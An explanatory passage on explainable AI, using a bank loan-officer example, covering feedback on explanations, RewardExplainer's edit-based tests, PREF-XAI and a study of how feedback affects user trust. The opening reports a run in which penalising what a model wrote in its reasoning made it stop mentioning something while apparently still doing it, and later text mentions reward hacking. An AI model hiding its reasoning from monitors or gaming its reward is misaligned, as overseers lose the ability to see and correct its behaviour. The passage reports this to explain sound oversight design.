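Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training was working. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the mentions to stop in the first run. That was one small run, so the figures may not apply to other models, but Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

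A loan model could respond to feedback in the same way. Suppose loan officers mark down every explanation that mentions an applicant's postcode because they think the postcode should not count. If the bank trains the model on those marks, the model may stop mentioning the postcode but keep using it. The officers object to how the model makes decisions, so the bank should remove the postcode from the decision and then confirm that changing it no longer affects the outcome.

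### Feedback from tests on the model

*RewardExplainer* explains a reward model and takes its feedback from that same model. A language model, the explainer, reads two answers to the same question and names a behaviour, such as giving a concrete example, that might explain why one scored higher.

The system then tests that claim with two edits, changing as little else as possible. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, whose score should rise, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, whose score should fall. The explainer trains on pairs in which an explanation that passes both tests is preferred to one that doesn't. The method of learning from choices is much the same as before, but the preferred explanation now depends on how the reward model scores the edited answers.

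In one setup, the share of explanations that passed both tests rose from 32% to 48%, and the explainer's accuracy at predicting which of two answers the reward model would score higher rose from 74% to 92%. He and colleagues tried three explainers on three reward models, and the share passing both tests rose by between 5 and 16 percentage points in all nine combinations. Even after these gains, more than half of the explanations in every combination failed at least one test.

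The tests also have weaknesses. A language model makes the edits, and when it adds an example it may also make the answer longer, so a higher score could be due to the length rather than the example. Once an explainer has trained on a test, a good result on that test is weaker evidence, because the explainer may have learned what scores well on it. The developer should therefore keep a different kind of test for the final check.

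He and colleagues also used the explanations to correct the reward model, a form of explanatory debugging in which a program does most of what Alice did by hand. They picked out behaviours unrelated to quality, added them to answers that people had rejected, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better answer. They report that this reduced reward hacking and largely preserved the model's general ability to judge answers.

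### Letting users choose the form but not the facts

The officer knows better than anyone whether he prefers a table to a paragraph or finds a term confusing, but he can't tell from a note whether it matches the program. The bank can therefore let him choose the form, wording and amount of background, but only from explanations that have passed a fixed test.

In *PREF-XAI*, the program discards every rule that has even one exception among the network's outputs on the available records before the user ranks anything. Users can't bring back a discarded rule through their preferences. Greco and colleagues describe this as perfect fidelity, but it holds only for those records, and a new applicant could still be an exception to a remaining rule.

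It matters that the test comes first and is not just one more property in the score. In this invented example, the officer's preferences give each note up to 10 points, and the bank considers adding up to 10 points for sufficiency, based on how often the cited facts guarantee a refusal:

| Facts cited in the note | Officer's preference | Probability of refusal | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
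| No steady income | 9 | 87.5% | 17.75 |
| No steady income and a short account history | 7 | 100% | 17 |
| The same two facts, with all the weights | 4 | 100% | 14 |

The combined score selects the first note because the officer likes it enough to make up for the missing fact. If the bank first discards every note below 100%, the score selects the second note, so the officer still gets the more readable of the two that pass.

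A fixed test can pass a bad explanation if the system is allowed enough attempts. Suppose the test relies on sampling and wrongly passes 5% of bad explanations. If the system generates 20 bad ones that the officer would like, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. The bank should test the selected explanation again with new samples before anyone reads it. It also needs to repeat the tests whenever the model changes, since the change may make a previously true explanation false.

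### How giving feedback affects trust

Asking users for feedback can change what they think of a system, even if the system stays the same. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments on this. The systems were right 80% of the time throughout and never learned, although the researchers told many participants that their feedback was improving the system.

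In the first experiment, 107 people checked whether a system had found the faces in 90 photographs. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, and others also corrected the boxes around the faces. Those who corrected the boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse. According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy in this kind of task. But in this experiment, trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, and the difference in estimated accuracy was not quite significant. The evidence for lower trust comes more from the team's earlier study, which shares some of its data with this one.

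The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that most influenced each classification. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the topic, and some also changed the highlighted words. Neither kind of feedback affected participants' trust or their estimates of the system's accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a box feels like fixing an obvious mistake, which makes the mistake memorable, while choosing the most relevant words feels more like teaching the system your own view. They didn't test that explanation directly, and the tasks also differed in other ways.

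In both text experiments, people thought the system was becoming more accurate, including those who had given no feedback. In the last experiment, they also rated its highlighted words as more relevant by the final round. If the bank asked its officers after a month whether the explanations had improved, they might well say yes even if a fault had stopped the feedback loop from updating on the first day. The bank should instead compare these officers' answers on new test files with those of officers who have received the standard note all along.
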